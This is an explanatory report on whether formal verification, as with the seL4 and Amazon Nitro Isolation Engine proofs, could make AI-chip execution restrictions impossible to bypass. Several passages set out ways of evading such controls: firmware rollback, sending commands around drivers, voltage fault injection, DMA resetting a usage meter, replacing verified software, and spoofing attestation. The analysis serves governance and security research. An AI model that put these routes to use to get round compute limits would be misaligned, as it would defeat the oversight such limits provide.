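# Formal verification of limits on what AI chips may run

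## AI chips, their firmware and machine-checked proofs

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used to train and run neural networks, and the best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Some researchers in AI governance propose that accelerators should enforce rules about their own use, called execution restrictions. For example, a chip might stop computing when a licence expires, or refuse to run a model that no authority has approved. A restriction does little if the chip's owner can turn it off, and the owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to try. One proposed remedy is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Engineers have already verified a few operating-system kernels, the privileged cores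 that control the rest of the system. It is still an open question whether the same methods, applied to the low-level code inside a chip, can show that nobody can get around a restriction.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons for such restrictions. They worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, military use by states, and people losing control of AI systems. Chips look like a good place to act because they can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, and because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Governments might use restrictions to enforce licensing rules or make export controls more precise. Chip companies also have a motive, since some customers buy cheap gaming GPUs for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

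None of this exists yet in the form the proposals need. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the literature, rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale, and found hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature. Ansari put on-chip off-switches and hardware-enforced licences in the third tier, "requires R&D", which means plausible but without a working prototype. On-chip limits on networking between accelerators are in the last tier, "speculative". None of the enforcement mechanisms Ansari lists checks, inside the chip, which model is running. The closest ones control whether the chip computes at all, or how many chips can work together.

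### From a user's program to the arithmetic units

Where a chip could block a job depends on the route the job takes. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced that route on Nvidia hardware in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*.

Suppose a user's program runs a language model by calling CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface. CUDA relies on a driver in two parts. The user-mode driver runs with the same privileges as the program, and the kernel driver runs inside the host computer's operating system. At the start, the user-mode driver asks the kernel driver for a channel, which is a queue for sending work to the GPU, and for direct access to a particular register on the chip. The kernel driver also exchanges messages with a small control processor on the GPU, separate from the arithmetic units. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez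 and colleagues, 2025) describes this processor's job as initialising the chip and managing its resources.

After this set-up, each piece of work goes as follows.

1. The user-mode driver translates a request, such as "copy these weights" or "launch this GPU program", into hardware commands and writes them into a memory buffer.
2. It adds an entry to the channel's queue giving the buffer's address and length.
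3. It writes the channel's number to the register it asked for earlier, known as the doorbell.
4. A fetch engine in the GPU hardware reads the queue entry, collects the commands, decodes them and hands them to the right part of the chip.
5. Copy engines move weights and inputs into the GPU's memory. Compute work goes to the streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the arithmetic units.

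The operating system takes no part in submitting the work. Nvidia designed it that way for speed, so Yan and colleagues had to set a hardware trap on the doorbell to see the commands. The control processor's firmware takes no part in submission either, because it did its work during set-up.

A check that refuses disallowed work is easiest to build in CUDA or the drivers, but it is also easiest to remove there, because the owner controls the host computer. Yan and colleagues modified the kernel driver and sent commands to the copy hardware without going through CUDA.

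The control processor is more promising because it runs code signed by the manufacturer. Its firmware could refuse to set up a channel. But there are no commands to inspect yet at that stage, so the decision can depend on who requests the channel or whether a licence is valid, but hardly on which model will run.

The fetch engine handles the commands themselves, but these consist of addresses and launch instructions, and a model's weights are just numbers in memory. The fetch engine is also circuitry, so adding a check there would probably require a new chip. The front end does already have some control over resources. *VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an undocumented setting there that divides the multiprocessors between graphics and computation. The researchers could change this setting from an ordinary application, which a restriction would have to prevent.

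The last option is to put a gate at the arithmetic units. A gate there can block all computation, but it has even less information about what the chip is computing.

### Firmware, and evidence as opposed to prevention

NIST, the US standards agency, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware. On a GPU, it includes the code on the control processors, and some of it comes with the driver and loads each time the chip starts. Anyone who can replace the firmware can delete a restriction it contains, so manufacturers use secure boot. The chip starts from code that the factory fixed in read-only memory. That code runs the next stage only if its cryptographic signature is valid, and each stage does the same for the one after. Recent Nvidia GPUs start this way, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

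A manufacturer's signature on old firmware stays valid after an update. If version 7 fixes a vulnerability in version 6, an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can reload version 6 unless the chip has rollback protection. In CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a design for open-source security hardware, the chip stores a minimum version number in fuses, which can't be reset once burned. A device running version 10 with a minimum of 7, for example, rejects version 6 but still accepts 7, 8 and 9. If version 9 turns out to have a vulnerability, the owner can reload it until someone raises the minimum, and a minimum raised by mistake can't be lowered.

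In attestation, the chip produces a signed statement about the firmware and software loaded on it, and somebody elsewhere checks the statement. The standard description is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It has three roles: a device produces evidence, a verifier evaluates it, and a "relying party" decides what to do with the result. Gu and colleagues found that the evidence from Nvidia's H100 GPU consists of 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

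Attestation produces evidence about what a chip has loaded, but does not by itself stop the chip from running it. The consequences of failing a check depend on what the relying party can withhold. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted model only after the device passes its check. This works because the device needs the key. An owner who already has the model and needs nothing from anyone else can fail the check and keep computing.

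Secure boot prevents unsigned firmware from running, but it does not check models, which are loaded later as data. The H100's attestation report has the same limit. The verifier checks it before the protected session starts work, so it contains nothing about models loaded afterwards. One could extend the measurements layer by layer to cover models too, and some governance proposals amount to this, but somebody would have to build it.

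Nvidia's security features for cloud computing, which it calls confidential computing, are also designed for a different threat. They protect a customer's job from the company that runs the data centre, and they treat the customer's own software as trusted. An execution restriction may have to stop the person submitting the job. The technology keeps improving, but it is still designed to protect the cloud customer. Ansari describes it as limited to single GPUs, while *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers systems of several GPUs with encrypted links between them.

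### A proof about eight lines of code

Here is a toy execution restriction, a meter that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work.

```
used = 0
for each job:
    c = cost(job)
    if used + c <= budget:
        used = used + c
        run(job)
    else:
        refuse(job)
```

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system should do. For the meter it could be: the total cost of the jobs that run never exceeds the budget. (Take the budget and all costs to be whole numbers, zero or more.)

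One can prove this for every possible sequence of jobs by finding an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass through the loop keeps true. A suitable invariant is that `used` equals the total cost of the jobs run so far and is at most `budget`. Both parts are true before the first job, because nothing has run and `used` is zero. Suppose they are true before some job of cost c. If the meter refuses the job, nothing changes. If it runs the job, `used` and the true total both grow by c, so they stay equal, and the test on the fourth line has established that the new value is within the budget. The invariant therefore holds for every sequence of jobs, and the specification follows from it.

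Testing, by contrast, means running the meter on some sequences of jobs and checking the results. Suppose the chip stores its numbers in 32 bits, so that values wrap around to zero at 4,294,967,296. If the budget is 100, `used` is 10, and someone submits a job costing 4,294,967,290, the sum wraps around to 4. That is below 100, so the meter runs the job, and `used` falls from 10 to 4. A tester who tries only sensible costs will never see this. Trying every pair of 32-bit values for `used` and c, at a billion tests a second, would take about 585 years.

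Anyone trying to prove the 32-bit version correct immediately finds the problem, because the step "`used` and the true total both grow by c" is false when the sum wraps. Testing `c <= budget - used` instead fixes this. The subtraction can't go below zero because the invariant ensures that `used` never exceeds `budget`.

Suppose the specification in the same example had been "`used` never exceeds `budget`", which sounds equivalent to the original. The broken 32-bit meter satisfies this version, since 4 is less than 100, so a computer would accept a valid proof even though the restriction would be useless.

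Proofs of this kind are far too long to check by eye, and AI systems increasingly write them. In *Lean*, a talk about the proof system of that name, De Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the result correct. People can accept such a proof without trusting its author, because a small separate program checks each step against the rules of logic. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that the aim is to concentrate trust in code and rules small enough to inspect, and that some trust always remains. The Lean project (2026) also hosts several independently written checkers, so that a bug in one shows up as a disagreement with the others.

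A machine-checked proof can still require trust in software outside the checker, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows. The security company got Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem in a few lines. Lean's checker was sound, but the proof used an optional shortcut that lets proofs rely on the output of compiled code. For one obscure string operation, that code disagreed with the mathematical definition, which created a contradiction from which anything could be proved. Anyone who checked Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have seen the extra one added by the shortcut.

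### Four claims

An implementation refines a specification when everything the implementation can do is something the specification allows. If B stands for the set of possible behaviours, refinement means that B(implementation) is contained in B(specification). Any guarantee of the form "this never happens" that is proved for the simple specification then also holds for the complicated code. The 32-bit meter does not refine the meter on paper, because it can run a job that uses four billion units on a budget of 100.

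Every such proof leaves some components unverified. Those that must work correctly for the security claim to hold are called the trusted computing base. The proof for seL4, the best-known verified kernel, runs from an abstract specification down to the C code, and the paper *seL4* lists the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code as assumed correct.

For a chip that refuses to run unapproved models, then, a convincing guarantee needs four things to be true.

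1. Someone can write the rule down precisely.
2. The firmware obeys the rule as written.
3. Every computation passes through the firmware's check.
4. The physical chip behaves as the proof's model of it says.

A limit on compute is fairly easy to write as a formal rule. A rule that allows only an "approved model" is much harder, because someone has to decide whether a model is still the same one after a single weight out of a trillion changes. A proof checker can't settle that. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, makes the general point that a human must still judge whether the formal statement captures what people meant.

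That the firmware obeys the rule is the claim that kernel verification was made for, and the one where its record is most relevant.

The claim about every computation is known as complete mediation, which means that all routes to a protected operation go through the check. Even a perfect proof about the meter does not cover jobs that reach the arithmetic units without passing through it. On Nvidia's GPUs, ordinary jobs go from the doorbell to the fetch engine with no firmware check on the way. Establishing complete mediation would require redesigning that route or showing that a check during set-up is enough.

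Proofs about software assume that the physical chip follows its instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines what each processor instruction does. This assumption is usually part of the trusted computing base. An attacker with physical access to the chip can try fault injection, such as briefly dropping the voltage at the instant of the meter's comparison, to make the processor compute something its ISA does not permit. If the attack succeeds, the job runs even though the meter's code is correct.

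How much each claim matters depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies evading a rule to look mostly for logical flaws, such as weak secure boot or mistakes in the code that validates licences. Well-funded groups outside government could also use voltage attacks, and states could edit circuits or corrupt the supply chain. He argues that hardware governance can tolerate some of these attacks if the tampering leaves traces an inspector could find. That standard is reasonable for a treaty, but it is weaker than a proof that nobody can bypass the restriction. Verified firmware would still remove the attacks that spread most easily. An attacker has to edit circuits one chip at a time, but a software bypass may work on every chip running the same firmware.

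## The seL4 microkernel and what its proof assumes

A microkernel is an operating-system kernel that contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. seL4 divides memory and processor time among programs, passes messages between them, and controls what each one can access. Device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs, and the kernel isolates them from one another. seL4 therefore has roughly 10,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

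The developers of seL4 finished proving in July 2009 that its C code meets its specification, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. No operating-system kernel had a machine-checked proof of its code before then. The control processor on an accelerator also runs privileged, low-level code, so seL4 is a good guide to what a proof about that code could achieve.

### From specification to machine code

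The proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel. The 2009 paper *seL4* covers three of them and relates them to one another in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how the kernel does it. It sometimes leaves a choice open. For example, the scheduler decides which thread (one running sequence of instructions) runs next. Under the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready or leave the processor idle.

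The executable specification describes how the kernel carries out its operations. The team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into Isabelle. In this version, the scheduler searches lists of waiting threads, starting with the highest priority.

Programmers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast. To prove anything about the C code, the team first had to define mathematically what C programs do, down to the layout of bytes in memory. They also avoided some C features, such as `goto`.

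The last description is the machine code that a compiler produces from the C. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The team later built a tool that proves, for a given compiled kernel, that the machine code behaves as the C code specifies. On processors with this proof, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base. This matters because the usual compiler, GCC, is many times larger than seL4 and probably has bugs.

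Two refinement proofs connect the abstract specification to the C code, and each works by induction, like the proof about the meter. For each proof, the team defined a relation R between states of the more detailed kernel and states of the simpler one. They then proved that, for every operation, if R links a detailed state c to a simpler state a, and the detailed kernel can go from c to c′, then the simpler kernel can go from a to some a′ that R links to c′. So if the two kernels start in linked states, the simpler one can match every step the detailed one takes.

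The proof models user programs as making arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so the theorem holds for malicious programs as well as buggy ones. This is encouraging for restrictions on what AI chips may run, since the person trying to evade a restriction will write the programs.

### Changing a thread's priority

Suppose a program asks seL4 to raise a thread's priority from 10 to 20. The kernel keeps a list of waiting threads for each priority level. If the thread is on list 10, the C function that handles the request removes it and, if the thread can run, adds it to list 20. The function then records 20 as the thread's priority.

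There are several ways to get this wrong.

- A program might ask for a priority level that doesn't exist. Without a check, the function would write past the end of the array of lists and overwrite other kernel data, which attackers can often exploit to take over a system.
- The function might record the new priority too early. It would then try to remove the thread from list 20 while it was still on list 10, and could corrupt both.
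- Another request might already have deleted the thread, so that the function changes memory that now holds something else.

Refinement rules out all three because the specification has no step that matches the damage, and the proof would fail at that point. To complete the proof, the team had to establish more than 150 invariants. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

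Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on another version of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code. The proof uncovered another 144. One was in the handling of interrupts, the signals that devices send to the processor. The hardware reports "no interrupt" as 255, but in one place the code checked for zero.

As with the toy meter, the proof guarantees only what the specification requires. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, so a kernel that ignored priorities would still refine it. Readers concerned with priorities need the executable specification, which fixes the order in which the scheduler picks threads.

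### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

A correct implementation of an insecure specification is still insecure, so the seL4 team separately proved three security properties, which the seL4 Foundation describes in *seL4 Proofs*. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation, availability means that it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality means that it can't learn other programs' information without authorisation.

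seL4 enforces these with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that give a program specific rights to a specific object, such as a block of memory. Availability also depends on how the kernel handles memory. A program that wants the kernel to create something for it has to supply the memory from its own share, so it can't use up anyone else's.

Integrity is the most useful of the three for an execution restriction. If an accelerator's control processor ran seL4, and writing to one register started the arithmetic units, the designers could give the capability for that register only to a small program that checks licences. The integrity theorem would then imply that no other program on the processor could write to the register, even if the owner had written all of them. That would establish complete mediation for the software on that processor.

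The seL4 theorem would not be enough on a current Nvidia GPU, where user programs submit work through the doorbell without involving the control processor. Its usefulness also depends on the right set-up. If the designers accidentally gave a second program the capability to start the arithmetic units, that program could start them too without violating the theorem. Some versions of seL4 have a verified start-up program that distributes capabilities according to a written plan, but people still have to write the plan correctly.

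Confidentiality is harder to carry over from a specification to code. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, the code could pick thread A when a secret bit is 0 and thread B when it is 1, which would satisfy the specification but leak the bit. The confidentiality proof therefore needs tight control over scheduling. Until June 2026, it required a fixed timetable compiled into the kernel, according to Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs. Developers can now load a new timetable while the system runs.

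### What the proof cost

The first proof covered about 8,500 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, more than 23 for each line of code. It took 11 person-years of work specific to seL4, plus about nine on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated in 2009 that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. In his 2026 article *seL4*, Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, says the proofs now total well over a million lines.

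Heiser also cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. This is partly because every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a new operation must be checked against all the old invariants, and a new invariant against all the old operations. For example, when the seL4 team added a faster way for programs to reply to messages, the change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. A new request that just bundled existing ones took less than a week to verify.

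If the square law held exactly, a specification three times the size of seL4's would take nine times the work, or about 100 person-years. Splitting it into three equal, independent modules would cut this to about 33 person-years, because the work for a specification of size n split into k such modules is proportional to k(n/k)², or n²/k. Heiser calls this kind of calculation highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would probably add up to more than the original. The parts of a small kernel also depend on each other too much to split easily.

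This is a strong reason to put the restriction in a small component of the accelerator firmware, with few connections to the rest. AI systems have begun to prove seL4 theorems automatically, which could greatly reduce the labour, but a smaller specification would still be easier for people to check.

### The same assumptions on an accelerator

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that must hold for the theorems to apply. Most are reasonable for a car or a drone whose owner wants it to work properly, but they are less reasonable when the owner is the attacker.

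About 340 lines of the Arm version are assembly code, which is written almost directly in machine instructions. These lines mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct control of hardware. People have reviewed them carefully, but the proof assumes they are correct. On an accelerator, similar code might switch the arithmetic units on and off, so a mistake there could defeat a restriction even if all the C was right. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a mistake of this kind in switching between threads, which could let one thread overwrite a register value that another was about to read. Verified Arm configurations had the flaw too, because the proof assumes that switching works.

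The proof makes a similar assumption about managing caches, which hold copies of recently used data. The same release fixed a critical bug that let a program with enough rights over memory crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. The bug was in every earlier version, including verified ones. On an accelerator, the effect of such a crash would depend on whether the arithmetic units need continuing permission from the firmware. If they do, the owner only loses computing time. If the firmware gives permission once and the units then run on their own, a crash could free them from later checks.

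The assumption about virtual memory is less worrying. The kernel uses this hardware mechanism to give each program its own view of memory, and the proof covers that protection. But people had to work out the necessary conditions for the kernel's own memory accesses, and the proof assistant doesn't check that they found them all. A control processor with simpler memory hardware might avoid this problem.

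The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code and assumes that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent state. On an accelerator, the boot process determines whether the verified firmware runs at all. An owner who gets an old or altered version past secure boot has defeated the restriction, even though the proof about the new version is still valid. Serious boot flaws can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one in the open-source project behind most server firmware.

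seL4's proof also makes the usual assumption that the processor follows its ISA, which means that nobody has tampered with it or pushed it outside its specified operating conditions. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if someone overclocks or irradiates the chip. The same goes for Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by accessing nearby memory very rapidly. An accelerator's owner controls its power supply and cooling, and so can break this assumption on purpose.

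An owner without laboratory equipment might have more success with direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor. seL4's proof assumes that there are no such devices or that they work correctly, because a network card given the wrong memory address could overwrite the kernel. System designers can limit which memory a device reaches with a hardware unit called an IOMMU, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that no verified version of seL4 takes it into account.

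On a GPU, the copy engines do this kind of memory access all the time, on instructions from user programs. If one of them could reach the memory where the toy meter stores `used`, the owner could reset the count to zero whenever it neared the budget, without exploiting any bug in the meter's code. A useful proof for an accelerator would therefore have to model the copy engines and the hardware that keeps them out of the firmware's memory. That would add substantially to what seL4's proof covers.

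Timing matters only for the confidentiality theorem. A program can sometimes work out a secret from how long another program takes to run, and the theorem doesn't cover these leaks. They matter for a restriction if the chip has to keep something secret. Checking the signature on a licence requires only a public key, which doesn't need to be secret. But attestation requires a private key, and an owner who extracted it could forge statements about what the chip had loaded.

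The seL4 Foundation believes that, in theory, further proofs could remove the software assumptions. Other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team verified a design for an earlier version of the boot code. Combining all this in one proof is still difficult. Even then, some assumption about the physical chip would always remain.

### Coverage in late 2026

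The theorems that apply depend on the processor. The table combines *Verified Configurations*, *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems (the Sydney research group behind seL4), and newer results from Proofcraft. It shows the version with the most proofs for each architecture, and some boards have fewer.

| Architecture | C code meets specification | Machine code matches C | Integrity | Confidentiality |
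|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm, 64-bit | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x86, 64-bit | yes | no | no | no |

The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm dates only from August 2026. RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can build chips for, has had the machine-code proof for longer. Heiser (2021) announced it in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* as the first for any 64-bit architecture.

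All these proofs cover only a single processor core. Proofcraft is working on a version in which each core runs its own copy of seL4, and the project is due to finish in the third quarter of 2028, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*. An accelerator with several control processors would need something similar, or a single processor that enforces the restriction. In June 2026, Proofcraft also finished verifying a new system for controlling processor time, so far only on RISC-V. It can limit how long a program runs on the control processor, but it wouldn't limit work on the arithmetic units.

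The seL4 Foundation knows of no functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every category of unverified code. One unverified x86 version had a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine, with help from the program managing it, run arbitrary code inside the kernel. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover and fixed several issues that Anthropic had reported.

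### Verified drivers and the owner of the machine

The best-known case for building on this work comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in the 2010s. seL4 has protected autonomous aircraft for years. In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone". *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) records that the system defeated every attack. The contest is useful evidence, but the participants had far less time than a chip's owner would have.

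In *flexHEG*, a talk about hardware for governing AI, Davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple) drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that HACMS had shown that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, and that if attackers and defenders were both as capable as possible, the defenders would win in software. He thinks this requires a lot of development but no new research into whether it is possible. His example is adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them, and he expects AI to make such work much cheaper. He is less confident about stopping physical attacks.

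seL4's record supports a somewhat weaker claim. The verified code has held up remarkably well, but until July 2026 a program could still crash some verified versions of the kernel through code that the proof took on trust. Davidad could reply that a defender at the limit would verify that code too, and the seL4 Foundation agrees that this is possible in principle. He may well be right about the limit, but seL4 hasn't reached it yet.

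Drivers are a sensible next target for verification. They make up about 70% of the code in the Linux kernel, and their bugs cause most operating-system failures, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers*. seL4 can already run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, and Heiser describes a shop till that handles its graphics this way. But the driver is still unverified, and this setup relies on the IOMMU to protect the rest of the system from it.

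A new driver can be much smaller than the Linux one, as when Heiser's group wrote a network controller driver in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. But a GPU is far more complicated than a network controller, and a proof about its driver would need a precise description of how the chip responds to commands. Yan and colleagues had to intercept Nvidia's commands just to find out what they were. A driver that misdirects a device's memory accesses can also break the DMA assumption, on which the kernel's own guarantees depend.

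Suppose someone verifies the GPU driver, and a company uses it with seL4 to protect a valuable model. An attacker breaks into a web-facing program on the server and tries to copy the weights from the GPU's memory. seL4 stops the program from accessing the driver, and the verified driver has no bug to exploit. The company benefits from this protection, so it has every reason to keep the software installed.

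Suppose the verified driver enforces the company's licence, and the company wants to run a model that the licence forbids. The company can erase seL4, install Linux with an ordinary driver, and send the GPU the same kind of commands as before. It doesn't need to find a flaw in the proof, because the verified driver is no longer running.

The GPU could be designed to run only if the host computer showed, by attestation, that it was running the verified driver. But the GPU's firmware would then perform that check, so the proof would have to cover the firmware. The owner might also use a compliant server to pass the attestation while another server sent the commands, unless the hardware tied the attestation to the server sending them.

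Davidad proposed verified drivers as a security measure, not as a way to restrict the owner. He wants limits that hold "regardless of what the owner tries to do", and his design puts the check on a secure processor attached to the accelerator. Verification can help enforce those limits only if it covers that processor's code, because secure boot can stop the owner from replacing that code.

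## Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The seL4 developers wrote a new kernel that they intended to verify. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, already had a working system that was too complicated to verify easily, so it found a way to leave most of that system unverified.

AWS rents out virtual machines (VMs), which behave like separate computers even though several share one server. Software called a hypervisor runs them. A flaw in the hypervisor could expose one customer's data to another customer on the same server, possibly a competitor.

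AWS has used its own Nitro Hypervisor since 2017. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor was poorly suited to a proof because it was not designed for verification and because, besides isolating virtual machines, it contains device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS. For servers with its new Graviton5 processor, AWS therefore moved the isolation logic into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and proved theorems about that component alone.

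### Splitting the hypervisor

The design follows the "separation kernel", a term the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that keeps the parts of a system apart but makes no decisions about them. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides when to create a VM, how much memory to give it, when to run it and when to move it to another server, but it no longer has the privileges to carry out these decisions itself. For any operation that touches a customer's VM, it must send a request, called a hypercall, to the Isolation Engine, which checks the request before acting. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the engine as the only component that mediates access to customer data in memory, processor registers, and input and output devices.

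Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, identifies control of the processor's "stage-two" tables as the main hardware feature the engine needs to isolate customers. A VM's operating system translates the addresses its programs use into what it treats as physical addresses. The processor then uses the stage-two tables to translate those into real locations in the server's memory. A VM can't reach any page of memory that is missing from its stage-two tables.

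If an attacker takes over the Nitro Hypervisor and asks the engine to add a page of VM A's private memory to VM B's tables, the engine rejects the request. If VM A shuts down, the engine erases the page before the hypervisor can give it to VM B. The attacker could still stop VM A from running, because the hypervisor controls scheduling and Amazon's theorems don't cover availability. But no bug in the hypervisor's drivers or business logic should be enough to expose VM A's data.

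Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, had already split Linux's built-in hypervisor into a small core and a set of untrusted services, then proved security properties of the whole system by verifying only the core. Mulligan names that system, SeKVM, as an inspiration, along with seL4 and CertiKOS, a verified kernel from Yale. Amazon's contribution was to put such a design into a commercial cloud.

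### What Amazon proved

The AWS team used Isabelle/HOL, the same proof assistant as the seL4 developers, and proved three kinds of property.

Functional correctness means the code does what its specification requires. The team wrote a contract for each function, with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. P describes the states in which other code may call the function, and Q describes the result. The proof shows that if P is true at the start, the function always finishes and Q is true at the end. This also rules out crashes and memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer.

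One contract covers a virtual processor that calls the engine to turn itself on, which makes no sense because the processor must already be on to make the call. Under this contract, the engine must return the error code `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged. Even this contract is long, because it must also describe all the earlier checks that the request must have passed.

To prove that a function f meets its contract, the team calculated its weakest precondition, wp(f, Q), which is the least demanding condition that guarantees the code ends in a state satisfying Q. They then had to prove that P implies wp(f, Q). In the 32-bit toy meter, for example, the weakest precondition for adding `used` and c without wrapping around is that their sum is below 4,294,967,296. The meter's precondition allows any value of c, so it doesn't imply this, and the proof fails at the line with the bug.

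The team wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of the programming language Rust that leaves out advanced features, to make such proofs easier. It also defined the meaning of μRust programs inside Isabelle.

In the confidentiality theorem, s ~ t means that two states of the system, s and t, look the same to an observer. According to the theorem, if s ~ t, and one step takes s to s′ and t to t′, then s′ ~ t′. Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Both public registers contain 0, while one private register contains 0 and the other contains 1, so the machines look the same to the observer. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private one contains 1. The public registers now differ, so the observer can work out the secret, and the program violates the theorem.

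The real theorem makes exceptions for information that the design permits to leave a VM. A reviewer would need to read those exceptions as carefully as the rest of the theorem, since one that is too broad could permit a leak.

Integrity here means that operations on one VM don't affect another VM's private state. On an accelerator, the same property could protect a meter's count or a licence's expiry date.

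The security proofs use a simplified specification in which each hypercall happens in a single step, and a refinement proof connects it to the detailed contracts. Real hypercalls can overlap because Graviton5 has 192 processor cores, so the AWS team also verified the locks that coordinate the cores, using two other tools, Iris and Verus. By comparison, seL4's current proofs cover only one core. The multicore work is encouraging for accelerators with several control processors, although no single proof checker covers the whole argument.

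### From announcement to release

Amazon (2025) announced the engine on 4 December 2025, together with a preview of Graviton5. The model and proofs were then about 260,000 lines long. They had grown to about 330,000 lines by 10 June 2026, when AWS made Graviton5 servers generally available. The engine is always on for customers who use these servers. Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores.

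By comparison, the first seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines. These totals are a poor measure of relative effort, since much of Amazon's is descriptions of the processor, the code and the desired properties. Neither Saidi nor Amazon Science says how many person-years the work took. The best evidence that it was affordable is that a company paid for it and shipped the result.

An ordinary laptop could check the quarter-million-line version of the proof in half an hour, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL*. This would be valuable for an international agreement on AI chips, because each government could check the proof for itself. To do so, it would need access to the proof and the source code. Saidi said in June that AWS planned to give third parties both for independent review.

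The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan claimed functional correctness "for all operations" in the announcement, but Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a narrower list in a 2026 conference talk. The proof covers the main hypercalls for managing VMs, power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of failed memory accesses. The team still has to verify the management of PCI devices and of the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers devices' signals to VMs.

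PCI is the standard way to connect devices such as GPUs and network cards to a server, so Amazon's proof, like seL4's, still has a gap around direct memory access. A proof about an accelerator would have to cover direct memory access from the start.

### What the proof takes on trust

Saidi lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the things the proof assumes to be correct. The team also had to describe the Graviton5 architecture and the behaviour of μRust in Isabelle, and a mistake in either description could mean that a valid theorem doesn't hold for the real server. To look for such mistakes, the team generated runnable code from its specifications and used it for testing, which is sensible but can miss rare cases.

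The assumption about the compiler may soon be unnecessary. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation directly from its 64-bit Arm machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Graviton5 also runs 64-bit Arm code, so the approach could work for the Isolation Engine. But the processor description would have to include the privileged instructions and memory tables that a hypervisor uses and a messaging library doesn't.

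The confidentiality theorem, like seL4's, covers only the leaks that its model includes. The seL4 Foundation calls this a standard limit of such proofs. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how AWS reduces the risk of other leaks, such as those through timing, by limiting which critical resources customers share.

### The same split on an accelerator

Accelerator firmware could use the same design. Most of it would manage power, schedule work and report errors. This part would be unverified and would have no direct access to the controls that start the arithmetic units. A small verified component would check each request against the restriction and operate those controls. By the square law that Heiser cites, verifying a component with a specification a tenth the size would take about a hundredth of the work.

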